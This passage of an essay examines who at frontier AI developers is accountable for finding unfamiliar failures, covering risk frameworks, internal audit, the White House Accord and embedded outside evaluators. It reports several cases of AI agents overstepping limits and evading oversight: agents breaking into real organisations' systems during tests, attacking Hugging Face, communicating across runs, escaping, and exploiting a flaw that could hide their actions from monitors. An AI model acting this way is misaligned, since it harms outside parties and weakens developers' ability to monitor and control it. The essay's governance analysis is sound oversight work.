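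Staff at Anthropic can report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the company promised that complaints about the officer could go to the board. This arrangement is strong for known rules, but the invented tester would have had no breach to report, since her agent's notes broke no rule in her company's framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a thorough rewrite that centres on "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports", according to the company's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An unexpected finding fits more easily into a report than into a fixed table of thresholds, but somebody has to make the finding first.

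Google DeepMind has moved the other way. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that help review risks, while version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also replaced a description of what staff should monitor after release, including attempted misuse and the results of continued testing, with a general reference to "post-market monitoring". The councils may still meet, but outsiders can't tell from version 3.0 who advises, who decides, who could overrule them or what the board sees.

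An incident in May 2026 shows why that matters. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares security incidents at three developers, recounts press reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real organisations during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Google said that the model stopped in each case and that the organisations had been told. It reportedly did not disclose the incident publicly at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. That judgement may have been reasonable, but the public doesn't know who at Google made it.

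### What the frameworks promise about unknown risks

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to compare these promises. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores range from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and a firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher initially scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

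Overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 overall and 75 on governance, where the median is 20, so most developers could improve considerably by adopting one another's commitments. The table shows the results most relevant to accountability.

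| Criterion (scores in per cent) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 35 | 49 | 12 | 49 |
| Executive risk officer | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Central function coordinating risk work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Internal audit | 0 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Board committee for risk | 90 | 25 | 10 or less | 90 |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0 | 75 | 10 | 75 |
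| Identifying unknown kinds of risk | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 |

In the last and most important row, nine of the twelve developers scored zero for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10. By contrast, ten scored 50 or more for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Developers have thus written very little about how an unknown risk would reach executives, though they have written a good deal about how executives will decide once a known risk does.

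Meta is a partial exception. Its framework describes periodic workshops on new threats, though it leaves their timing and format open. Meta also commits to designing new tests for the threats the workshops identify, but only if a model could carry out a threatening scenario from start to finish. Still, Meta's example makes it harder for other developers to argue that such a commitment can't be written down.

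These scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They graded published text, so the scores reflect the quality and detail of a company's document rather than its practices. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework promised to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward having a process, regardless of its quality. The study has possible conflicts of interest too. Its criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of this one, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the developer that came third.

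The developers could also object that nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in so young a field. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes the frameworks without scoring them, gives a more favorable picture and lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among their recurring features. Both can be right, since a company may mention oversight without saying who does it. But the field's youth doesn't explain the near-zero scores for unknown risks very well, because OpenAI had a commitment on unknown risks in 2023, when the field was even younger.

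### When the work is everyone's

Even a developer with excellent people may divide the work so finely that no one sees the whole problem. Raftari concludes that before the attack on Hugging Face, the teams for model testing, research infrastructure and corporate security each had only part of the information and made local decisions without a shared understanding of the incident. Larger organisations outside the AI industry have the same trouble. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), by Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, examines AI oversight at the luxury group LVMH, which has more than 50 business units. One of its four main findings is "inconsistent accountability in risk oversight". The group had issued a charter and made each unit accountable for putting it into practice, but in 2024 headquarters was still working out how to check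 whether they had. A luxury group is only loosely comparable to a frontier developer, but the case suggests that declaring everyone accountable achieves little until someone can ask each unit what it has done.

A developer can also search its own records carefully and miss something. After Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, it reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents in July. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had missed because the first review left out some sessions. Raftari concludes that a clean result means little unless the company can show that its search was complete. There is no suggestion that anyone hid the fourth case. Anthropic found the gap, reported it and asked METR for an independent investigation, which speaks well of the people involved. But the first review had no built-in check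 for skipped sessions.

Raftari proposes to address fragmentation by naming owners for each high-risk test of an agent. The developer would appoint someone accountable for the test programme, and the operator of the test environment would appoint an owner for the environment. A security lead would check that the agent could not escape and would have the authority to stop it. An incident lead would handle evidence, notifications and repairs. In a small team, one person could hold several of these posts, provided everyone knew which. Before the test, the owners would sign an authorisation record that fixed the model version, the permitted targets, the tools and passwords available, the time limit, the monitoring and the conditions for stopping. After an incident, no one could restart the work until they had tested the repair and recorded who approved the restart.

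Such a record would have shown who approved the return to testing on 7 July and on what evidence, which OpenAI's technical report leaves open. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, want similar records for individual actions, showing what evidence the agent used, how uncertain it was and which rule allowed the action. They would let agents take low-risk actions alone, have a person confirm medium-risk ones and send high-risk ones for independent checking. They also warn that an organisation can formally keep human reviewers after those reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to do the job.

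The stop conditions are more ambitious. Raftari proposes a system that would estimate, throughout a test, the probability *L* that agents will cross a forbidden boundary within a set period. It would use six warning signs: repeated failure at the task, probing of boundaries, unexpected contact with outside systems, communication between separate runs, changes in the agent's privileges, and loss of visibility into what the agent is doing. The developer would set two thresholds beforehand. If *L* fell between the two, the test would pause for independent review. If *L* reached the upper threshold, the system would block the action and end all related runs.

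By 27 June OpenAI's responders had established that agents were probing the network and communicating across runs, which are two of the six signs. A rule of this kind might have required them to justify continuing, but without one they could simply advise that there was no need to stop. Because the signs describe what agents do, they may also help detect a failure that is on nobody's list of dangerous capabilities. But the result depends on the thresholds, and Raftari gives no values for them. Probing is normal in a test that asks agents to attack software, so a cautious threshold would constantly halt the work.

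So far the design exists only on paper. Its single author, Raftari, worked from public documents and sets out experiments that could prove it wrong. Raftari hypothesises that fixed thresholds and a central incident commander contain trouble faster than case-by-case judgement, but the paper does not test this. The design also assigns owners to particular tests. If an odd pattern appears in ordinary work, as in the tester's case, or only across a year of unrelated runs, there may be no authorisation record and no named owner.

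### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that executives will act on bad news comes from what OpenAI did after July. In August it paused work on Astra, its next flagship model, because the model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It also suspended about two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and Constantin reports that it put its largest planned training run on hold. After the escape of 20 September, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. At the end of September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

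OpenAI acknowledges that it releases models more slowly because of its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough at each stage of training. It also presents the September halt as a sacrifice in a competitive market. No regulator is known to have ordered any of these steps, and an outside body would have struggled to act as quickly.

How much the pauses support this view depends on their timing. All of them followed a public attack on another company, when journalists and politicians were watching. Before the attack, according to the *New York Times*, executives had put speed ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring. A sceptic can fairly say that OpenAI's leaders stopped once ignoring the problem had become worse for the company than dealing with it. The September halt is the most persuasive reply, because this time the company's own monitors caught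 the escape early and the response went well beyond the one run that had gone wrong. It suggests that the company had learned something, at least while the events of July were recent.

The August pause was also awkward because the executives bound by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* were in charge of revising it when its rule on halting development first applied. Under that rule, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke its rule, and a framework from 2023 probably did need work. But Stelling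 and colleagues argue that when companies revise a framework near an important release and don't explain each change, outsiders can hardly tell whether they are learning or backsliding.

### What could hold executives to a pause

OpenAI's executives chose each of these pauses. If they had decided not to pause, the board's Safety and Security Committee could in principle have overruled them. The best-known attempt by a frontier developer's board to overrule its chief executive failed. On 17 November 2023, before that committee existed, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back in charge by 22 November, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

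This episode is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because a law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. No one has yet seen a board at a frontier developer try to stop a particular dangerous model, so no one knows whether it would succeed. The episode does show that a board's legal power over executives can have little effect when the staff and the largest investor side with the executives. A committee that wanted to reverse a popular release would have to deal with the same staff and investor.

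A public promise is another possible restraint, since outsiders can at least cite it. Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues gave this commitment 50 per cent, the joint highest score for that criterion. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the unilateral pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

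The case for the change is that if one careful company stops while others carry on, its rivals will still develop the dangerous capability, and the careful company may lose its influence over how they do so. The older policy already included a version of this argument. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had reached the same capability without them, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage when rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publicly explaining its change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI did not do when they weakened their policies. They also report the opposing concern that if every company measures itself against its rivals, one company lowering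 its standards gives the rest a reason to follow.

Anthropic still pauses work when it sees a reason to. After its models entered real organisations' systems, it suspended external cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. But removing the pledge made its decisions harder for others to challenge. When a company has promised to pause under stated conditions, its staff, its board and the public can demand to know why it carried on. If pausing is purely a matter of judgement, executives may judge well every time, but others have little basis for holding them to account if they don't.

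OpenAI partly admitted the problem in a statement of 30 November. It proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems. It also said it would rather give up building superintelligence than risk losing control of it. OpenAI wants the same rules to apply to all leading developers, so that cautious companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage to reckless ones. The company had just paid for a pause of its own, and its statement is a fairly direct acknowledgement that executives' good intentions are under strain and that they would like someone else to hold their competitors to the same standard.

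## The view that a separate risk and audit function should be accountable

According to the *New York Times*, two employees warned OpenAI executives about monitoring. Those executives were also responsible for getting the models out on time. Supporters of a separate risk and audit function object to giving the same people both roles, whoever they are. They would leave executives in charge of training and release, but have other employees, whose rewards don't depend on a launch, check how the company looks for failures and what it does about them. These employees could report directly to the board.

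Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another that knows more and has somewhat different interests. A company's board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but many directors work part-time and learn about risks from the managers they oversee. A head of research whose career would benefit from releasing a model has a reason to play down its risks, so the board can get too rosy a picture even if nobody lies. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describe the same effect across a whole company. Where managers gain from reporting good news, each level filters out some of the bad news, and the people at the top may see only a small fraction of the information they need.

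A permanent function also outlasts any one project. Schuett wants auditors to work continuously rather than on a particular model's timetable. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adds that auditors who stay with a company can follow a repair over time. At OpenAI, such a function could have kept the warning signs of May, June and July in one record.

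### How the three lines divide the work

The usual design for such a function is the three lines model, which took shape around 2000 and became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the standard version. In a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75 per cent of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), however, found no sign of the model in the public documents of big technology companies and AI research labs, and described what it would look like there.

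The first line is the people who do the work, which at an AI company means the research and product teams. They also manage the risks of that work. They identify risks from published lists, incident databases and imagined scenarios, estimate their likelihood and severity, and reduce them, for example by retraining a model or restricting access to it. Responsibility runs from the project lead up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility between two executives because that can dilute it.

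The second line is a risk team, usually alongside legal and compliance staff. They write procedures, give the product teams expertise they lack, and challenge those teams' judgements. They also track figures such as the number of incidents and identified risks. A chief risk officer leads the team, answers for the risk process as a whole, and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett is wary of giving this work to a developer's existing safety researchers, since such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

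Internal audit is the third line. Its staff check the work of the product teams and the risk team. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, usually through the board's audit committee, and senior managers may not interfere. The chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive advises it on how far to trust that account. Outside auditors may add their own checks, but they are not part of the three lines.

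A risk can go unmanaged because nobody has the job of managing it, because two teams each assume the other does, or because the person responsible lacks the time, knowledge or information. The company then leaves that risk out of its total, judges the total acceptable and releases a model without the precautions it needed. Assigning risks to particular managers should expose the ones that nobody has taken on. Internal auditors then look for gaps in the whole arrangement, including how the company has set up its three lines. In 2023 Schuett conceded that no public data showed how many AI incidents came from such gaps. At least one probable case has since emerged. According to OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either the company's safety or its security categories.

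### The tester's finding on its way to the board

Suppose the invented tester's company had all three lines. She records the notes that her coding agent has been leaving for its later sessions, and the record goes to the manager who owns the agent's risks. He thinks the agent has picked up a habit from human programmers. He may be right, but he also has a release in three weeks, which gives him a reason to favor that explanation.

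The risk team would also see the record and ask him for evidence. Its staff would find nothing similar among the risks the company already tracks, so they would have to open a new entry and find someone to own it. If they and the manager disagreed, the chief risk officer could take the question to the chief executive or the board's risk committee. A thumbs-up in a chat channel would no longer end the matter, because the entry would stay open until someone made a decision.

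Internal auditors probably wouldn't examine the notes that week. Some months later, they might sample the oddities that testers had recorded and trace what became of each. If nobody had followed up the notes, the auditors would tell the audit committee, which would know whom to question, and would ask how many other observations had also been neglected.

This still doesn't settle who can stop the agent that afternoon. The risk team's job is to challenge and the auditors' job is to report, so only the operating managers can switch the agent off unless the board has also given someone else that power. The risk team might also never hear about the notes. Schuett repeats a warning from earlier critics that a risk team may not realise it sees only what the product teams choose to show it.

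### What internal auditors would examine

Internal audit in this sense is a permanent unit with a fixed place in the company, and a safety team that reviews its own tests does not qualify. Its charter, the document that sets out its duties and powers, would cover all of the company's risk management. The auditors could tell the board if someone refused them a document or a meeting. A chief audit executive who thought senior managers had accepted too much risk would first raise it with them and, if that failed, would have to go to the board.

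Schuett suggests reviews of perhaps two to four weeks, ideally with at least two people on each. Some would address a narrow question, such as whether a process meets a particular legal requirement, while others would be open-ended searches for as many flaws as possible. Auditors might recalculate a risk estimate themselves, or ask an engineer to break a policy and see whether anyone noticed. At the tester's company, they could plant a few suspicious notes in the code and see who reported them.

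Internal audit could also give employees a confidential place to report concerns. With such a unit, the two OpenAI employees could have taken their warning to someone obliged to tell the board. Schuett acknowledges that taking confidential reports from employees is not a typical job for auditors.

Gomez and colleagues sort possible audits into three levels. The last column of the table applies each to the tester's agent.

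| Level | What auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | Question about the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests and safeguards reflect how the model really behaves | Quickly | Do any tests look for messages between sessions? |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | More slowly | Would a monitor detect the notes, and would anyone respond? |
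| Governance | Who decides, who can overrule them and whether bad news reaches them | Slowest | Who could have stopped the agent, and did they know? |

Auditing at only one level can mislead. Auditors who test whether a company would detect an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards don't learn how often such attempts succeed. Gomez and colleagues also cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities. Auditors who read only those documents might have been satisfied. Combining the levels costs the most, but auditors may then catch at one level a failure they missed at another.

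Auditors' conclusions are limited by what they are allowed to see. Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly safe to share, but they mainly show what a company intends. Interviews and incident records show what people actually do. At OpenAI, for instance, the incident response plan alone would not have revealed that on-call staff had advised letting the test continue on 27 June. System logs, test results and model weights are the most sensitive material because a leak could be dangerous. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest secure rooms, time limits and different levels of permission. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

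### Who would do the work

Schuett would start with a chief audit executive and two full-time staff, and grow the team to between three and five over two years. At a company that runs tens of thousands of training exercises at once, a team of that size could read only a sample of the records. Its members would need to know how companies build frontier models, how auditing works and how to give executives unwelcome news. Schuett doubts that anyone has all the qualities he lists. He would train some experienced auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing, but he admits that he has no recommendation for finding the chief audit executive.

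Hiring an outside firm would be quicker. The firm would bring established methods and look more independent, but it would know less about the company's technology, and the company would have to share sensitive information outside its own security. The firm might also be trying to sell the company consultancy services. In-house auditors avoid most of these problems, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. If the auditors came from the company's safety teams, they could be checking controls they had recently helped design, unless the company imposed a waiting period.

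Gomez and colleagues think a mixture of in-house and outside auditors is the most flexible arrangement. An internal chief audit executive would plan the work and hire specialists for particular audits, and could keep the most sensitive material to herself. Somebody would have to decide in advance who owns findings that employees and outsiders produce together. The balance can also change over time, as it did at Monzo, a British bank that moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

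### Support among experts, and the evidence

In a survey by Schuett and others, 86 per cent of 51 respondents (about 44 people) agreed or strongly agreed that AGI labs should have an internal audit team. AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The respondents came from these companies, universities and civil society. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been around ten percentage points either way. The survey dates from 2023 or earlier, so it can't reflect anything learned from the incidents of 2026. Respondents who wanted companies to have internal auditors also didn't necessarily think those auditors should be accountable for the search for new failures.

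There is less evidence that the arrangement works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk in any industry, and he treats its failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit on its own. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Other studies link internal audit to better detection of fraud. But a manager's perception that risk has fallen is weak evidence that it has, and auditors already know how to look for fraud.

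Frontier developers have hardly tested the idea. In 2023, Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did have one, but he thinks such teams at big technology companies often neglect AI's risks to society. In a more recent comparison by Stelling and colleagues, the published frameworks of all three developers scored poorly on internal audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now adds some outside pressure by asking signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance.

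### Risk owners, and risks that nobody owns yet

Campos and colleagues, who mostly work at SaferAI, the non-profit behind those scores, say in more detail who should answer for what. Each risk would have an owner, a senior manager personally responsible for managing it. A chief risk officer would answer for the risk management process but own no risks, so that the person challenging a decision would not also be defending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would not have met this rule, because the officer helped approve releases under the 2025 policy. A central risk team would support the chief risk officer, a board committee would oversee senior managers, and internal and external auditors would test whether these arrangements worked.

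The company would keep a register listing each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, and the plan for dealing with it. The register would also pair measurements of danger with measurements of protection. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model reaches 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. The company must then meet a stated level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. If it can't meet that level, development stops. Because the rule is specific, the board can ask the owner of the cyber risk whether the company has met the requirement and get a clear answer.

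The tester's notes have no entry in the register, so they have no owner. For risks missing from the register, Campos and colleagues propose open-ended red-teaming, which is not limited to a list of categories. Both employees and outsiders would do this during training and before release, with enough time, expertise and access to explore the system methodically. The company would promise not to interfere with or suppress the outsiders' findings. The more serious a discovery looked, the more thoroughly staff would examine it, and a severe new risk would lead to a fresh analysis. For example, a company may have estimated the risk of biological weapons from what its model learned in training. If the model can also take in very long documents, it may gain dangerous knowledge from what a user supplies, and the company has to change its estimate.

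The framework names no owner for the red-teaming itself. The chief risk officer seems the natural choice, since he or she is already accountable for the risk process, which includes identifying unknown risks. A company could also make the chief risk officer accountable for every new finding until another manager accepts responsibility for it. The notes would then have had an owner from the first day, while everyone was still arguing about whether they mattered.

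### The White House Accord

In September 2026, six companies promised to adopt something like this arrangement when the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". The steps are voluntary for now, but the signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn them into law later.

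The signatories promised four layers of checks, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. A board committee will oversee this work and receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

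This is close to the three lines model, and the new internal team does much of the work of internal audit. But the text requires only the outside auditor and the board committee to be independent, so a company could apparently put the internal team under the same executive who runs the controls.

It is also unclear whether the team has to look for anything new. *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (Report, 2026), a news agency's summary, describes specialised units that would also help identify potential threats. The text it summarises is narrower, and has the team ensure that "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A team could do that perfectly without searching for failures that the controls were not designed to detect. The signatories do endorse processes that identify issues promptly, but they don't assign any particular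 team to find unfamiliar ones.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards. Until they have some, a clean report on one company may not mean the same as a clean report on another.

On 3 December, government officials met representatives of the companies and set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. The White House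 announced these deadlines, which show little about how far each company has got. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety and security, so it should find that step easier than building an independent audit team in three months.

### Can auditors find what nobody has listed?

Auditors usually compare what a company does with a standard, and an unfamiliar failure has no standard yet. If auditors had examined OpenAI in May 2026 using a checklist drawn from its published safety framework, they might have approved its tests for dangerous capabilities without asking whether agents were writing to one another. Schuett replies that audits can also be open-ended searches for new risks, and that auditors can hire a red team to check whether the other two lines have missed anything.

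A better reply is that auditors can examine the search itself. Without imagining a message board, they could have found the weak monitoring of OpenAI's training runs, the May sighting that was not followed up, or the published warning about ExploitGym. Checking that a set of records is complete is ordinary audit work, and Anthropic's first review of its test sessions omitted that step.

These auditors would still need to know enough to realise that training runs deserved closer monitoring, even though OpenAI's own experts had underestimated the model. They would also be slow. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, far longer than OpenAI had between the June alert and the break-in. Auditors might have found the weakness in the spring, but OpenAI would still have needed people on call.

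Extra lines can also blur responsibility. Davies and Zhivitskaya, quoted by Schuett, warn that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Product managers may take less care because a risk team will check their work, and the risk team may relax because auditors will check theirs. Schuett thinks some duplication is justified where a gap could be catastrophic. That is reasonable as long as each group has a different question to answer, but the Accord gives both the internal team and the board committee the duty of ensuring that problems are fixed, so each could wait for the other to act. An internal team that arranges the repairs would also be checking its own work.

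Executives may object more to the delay. Schuett accepts that auditors could hold up a release by weeks or months if they found a serious flaw in a risk assessment. He argues that the company may benefit too, and points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This only partly supports his case, because investors reacted to a visible, embarrassing error, whereas a company that releases a model with a hidden failure may suffer no losses for years.

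The shortage of skilled staff is harder to address in the short run. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors with ordinary computer security experience can do much of the work of auditing systems, and that reviewing governance takes even less knowledge of AI. Companies can hire specialists for the rest. But the risk team needs expertise every day, because its job is to challenge researchers about their own models. Anyone who can do that well could probably get a job building them.

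Internal auditors in other industries also have a reputation for arriving too late and siding with managers. Schuett attributes this mainly to how companies set up their audit teams and whom they hire. A chief audit executive who reports directly to the board would at least make it harder for directors to remain ignorant. But she could only inform them, not give them any more power to stop a release that the staff and the largest investor wanted.

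## The view that outside assessors are needed inside the companies

People who want outside assessors inside the companies worry that a chief audit executive draws her salary from the company and can usually report her findings only to its directors. If a frontier developer searches badly for failures, the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, and outsiders never see reports to the audit committee. An embedded assessor works for another organisation and can publish at least part of what she learns.

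An outside assessor also hasn't grown used to the company's assumptions. She might have underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face, as OpenAI's own experts did, but she would have had no launch date to protect and no earlier estimate to defend. Some evidence suggests that an outside perspective helps. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. In March, METR had published a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one METR staff member also found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

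Outside assessors can also compare companies. METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report published in May 2026. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A developer's own staff could not have compiled that list because they cannot read rivals' records. An assessor who has seen agents improvise a message board at one company can look for the same behavior at another, if her confidentiality agreements allow it.

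### From finished models to continuing access

Outside testers began with models that were nearly ready for release. METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude at this stage, and later insisted that the work should not be called an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, that METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. By November 2025 the practice had grown, and OpenAI described outside teams applying their own methods to GPT-5 to test for deception, offensive cyber skills and the ability to work alone for long periods.

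METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public can use them. The later attack on Hugging Face confirmed this, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. Testing it just before public release would have been too late to prevent the attack.

METR then began to review developers' own arguments about risk. In May 2026 it examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on models automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's size, its questions and the conclusions drawn from it. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took the planned changes into account but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. As an outsider, METR had persuaded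 Anthropic to revise its published reasoning and could go on disagreeing in public, which an internal auditor could hardly have done, but it couldn't make Anthropic do anything about the risk itself.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing this. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment and give the evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have since delivered rather different things.

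### What Anthropic has given METR

In mid-October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge these as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

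These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about revealing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is creating three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, which is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face, which has shown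 that it can catch a developer's agents.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, one of several vendors quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. He says large banks get whole teams of inspectors with rotating staff and decades of practice, while METR's six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. His concern about numbers is reasonable, since Anthropic had far more than six people available and still missed an incident in its own records. By 5 November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it is too early to tell how much the new access improves its findings.

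### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's and Apollo's announcements at length. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The terms of the agreements differ a good deal between assessors.

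| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Whom it may talk to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others once OpenAI is involved | Two reports, after redactions |
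| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of that run's checkpoints, agents' transcripts and monitoring records | Not specified | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after the main training | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, but no results on internal-only models |
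| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems; details not specified | OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

(A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training.)

Apollo will test four claims, each of which would point to a failure if false: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can remove confidential evidence on which a conclusion rests, and Apollo may then explain how much the omission weakens that conclusion.

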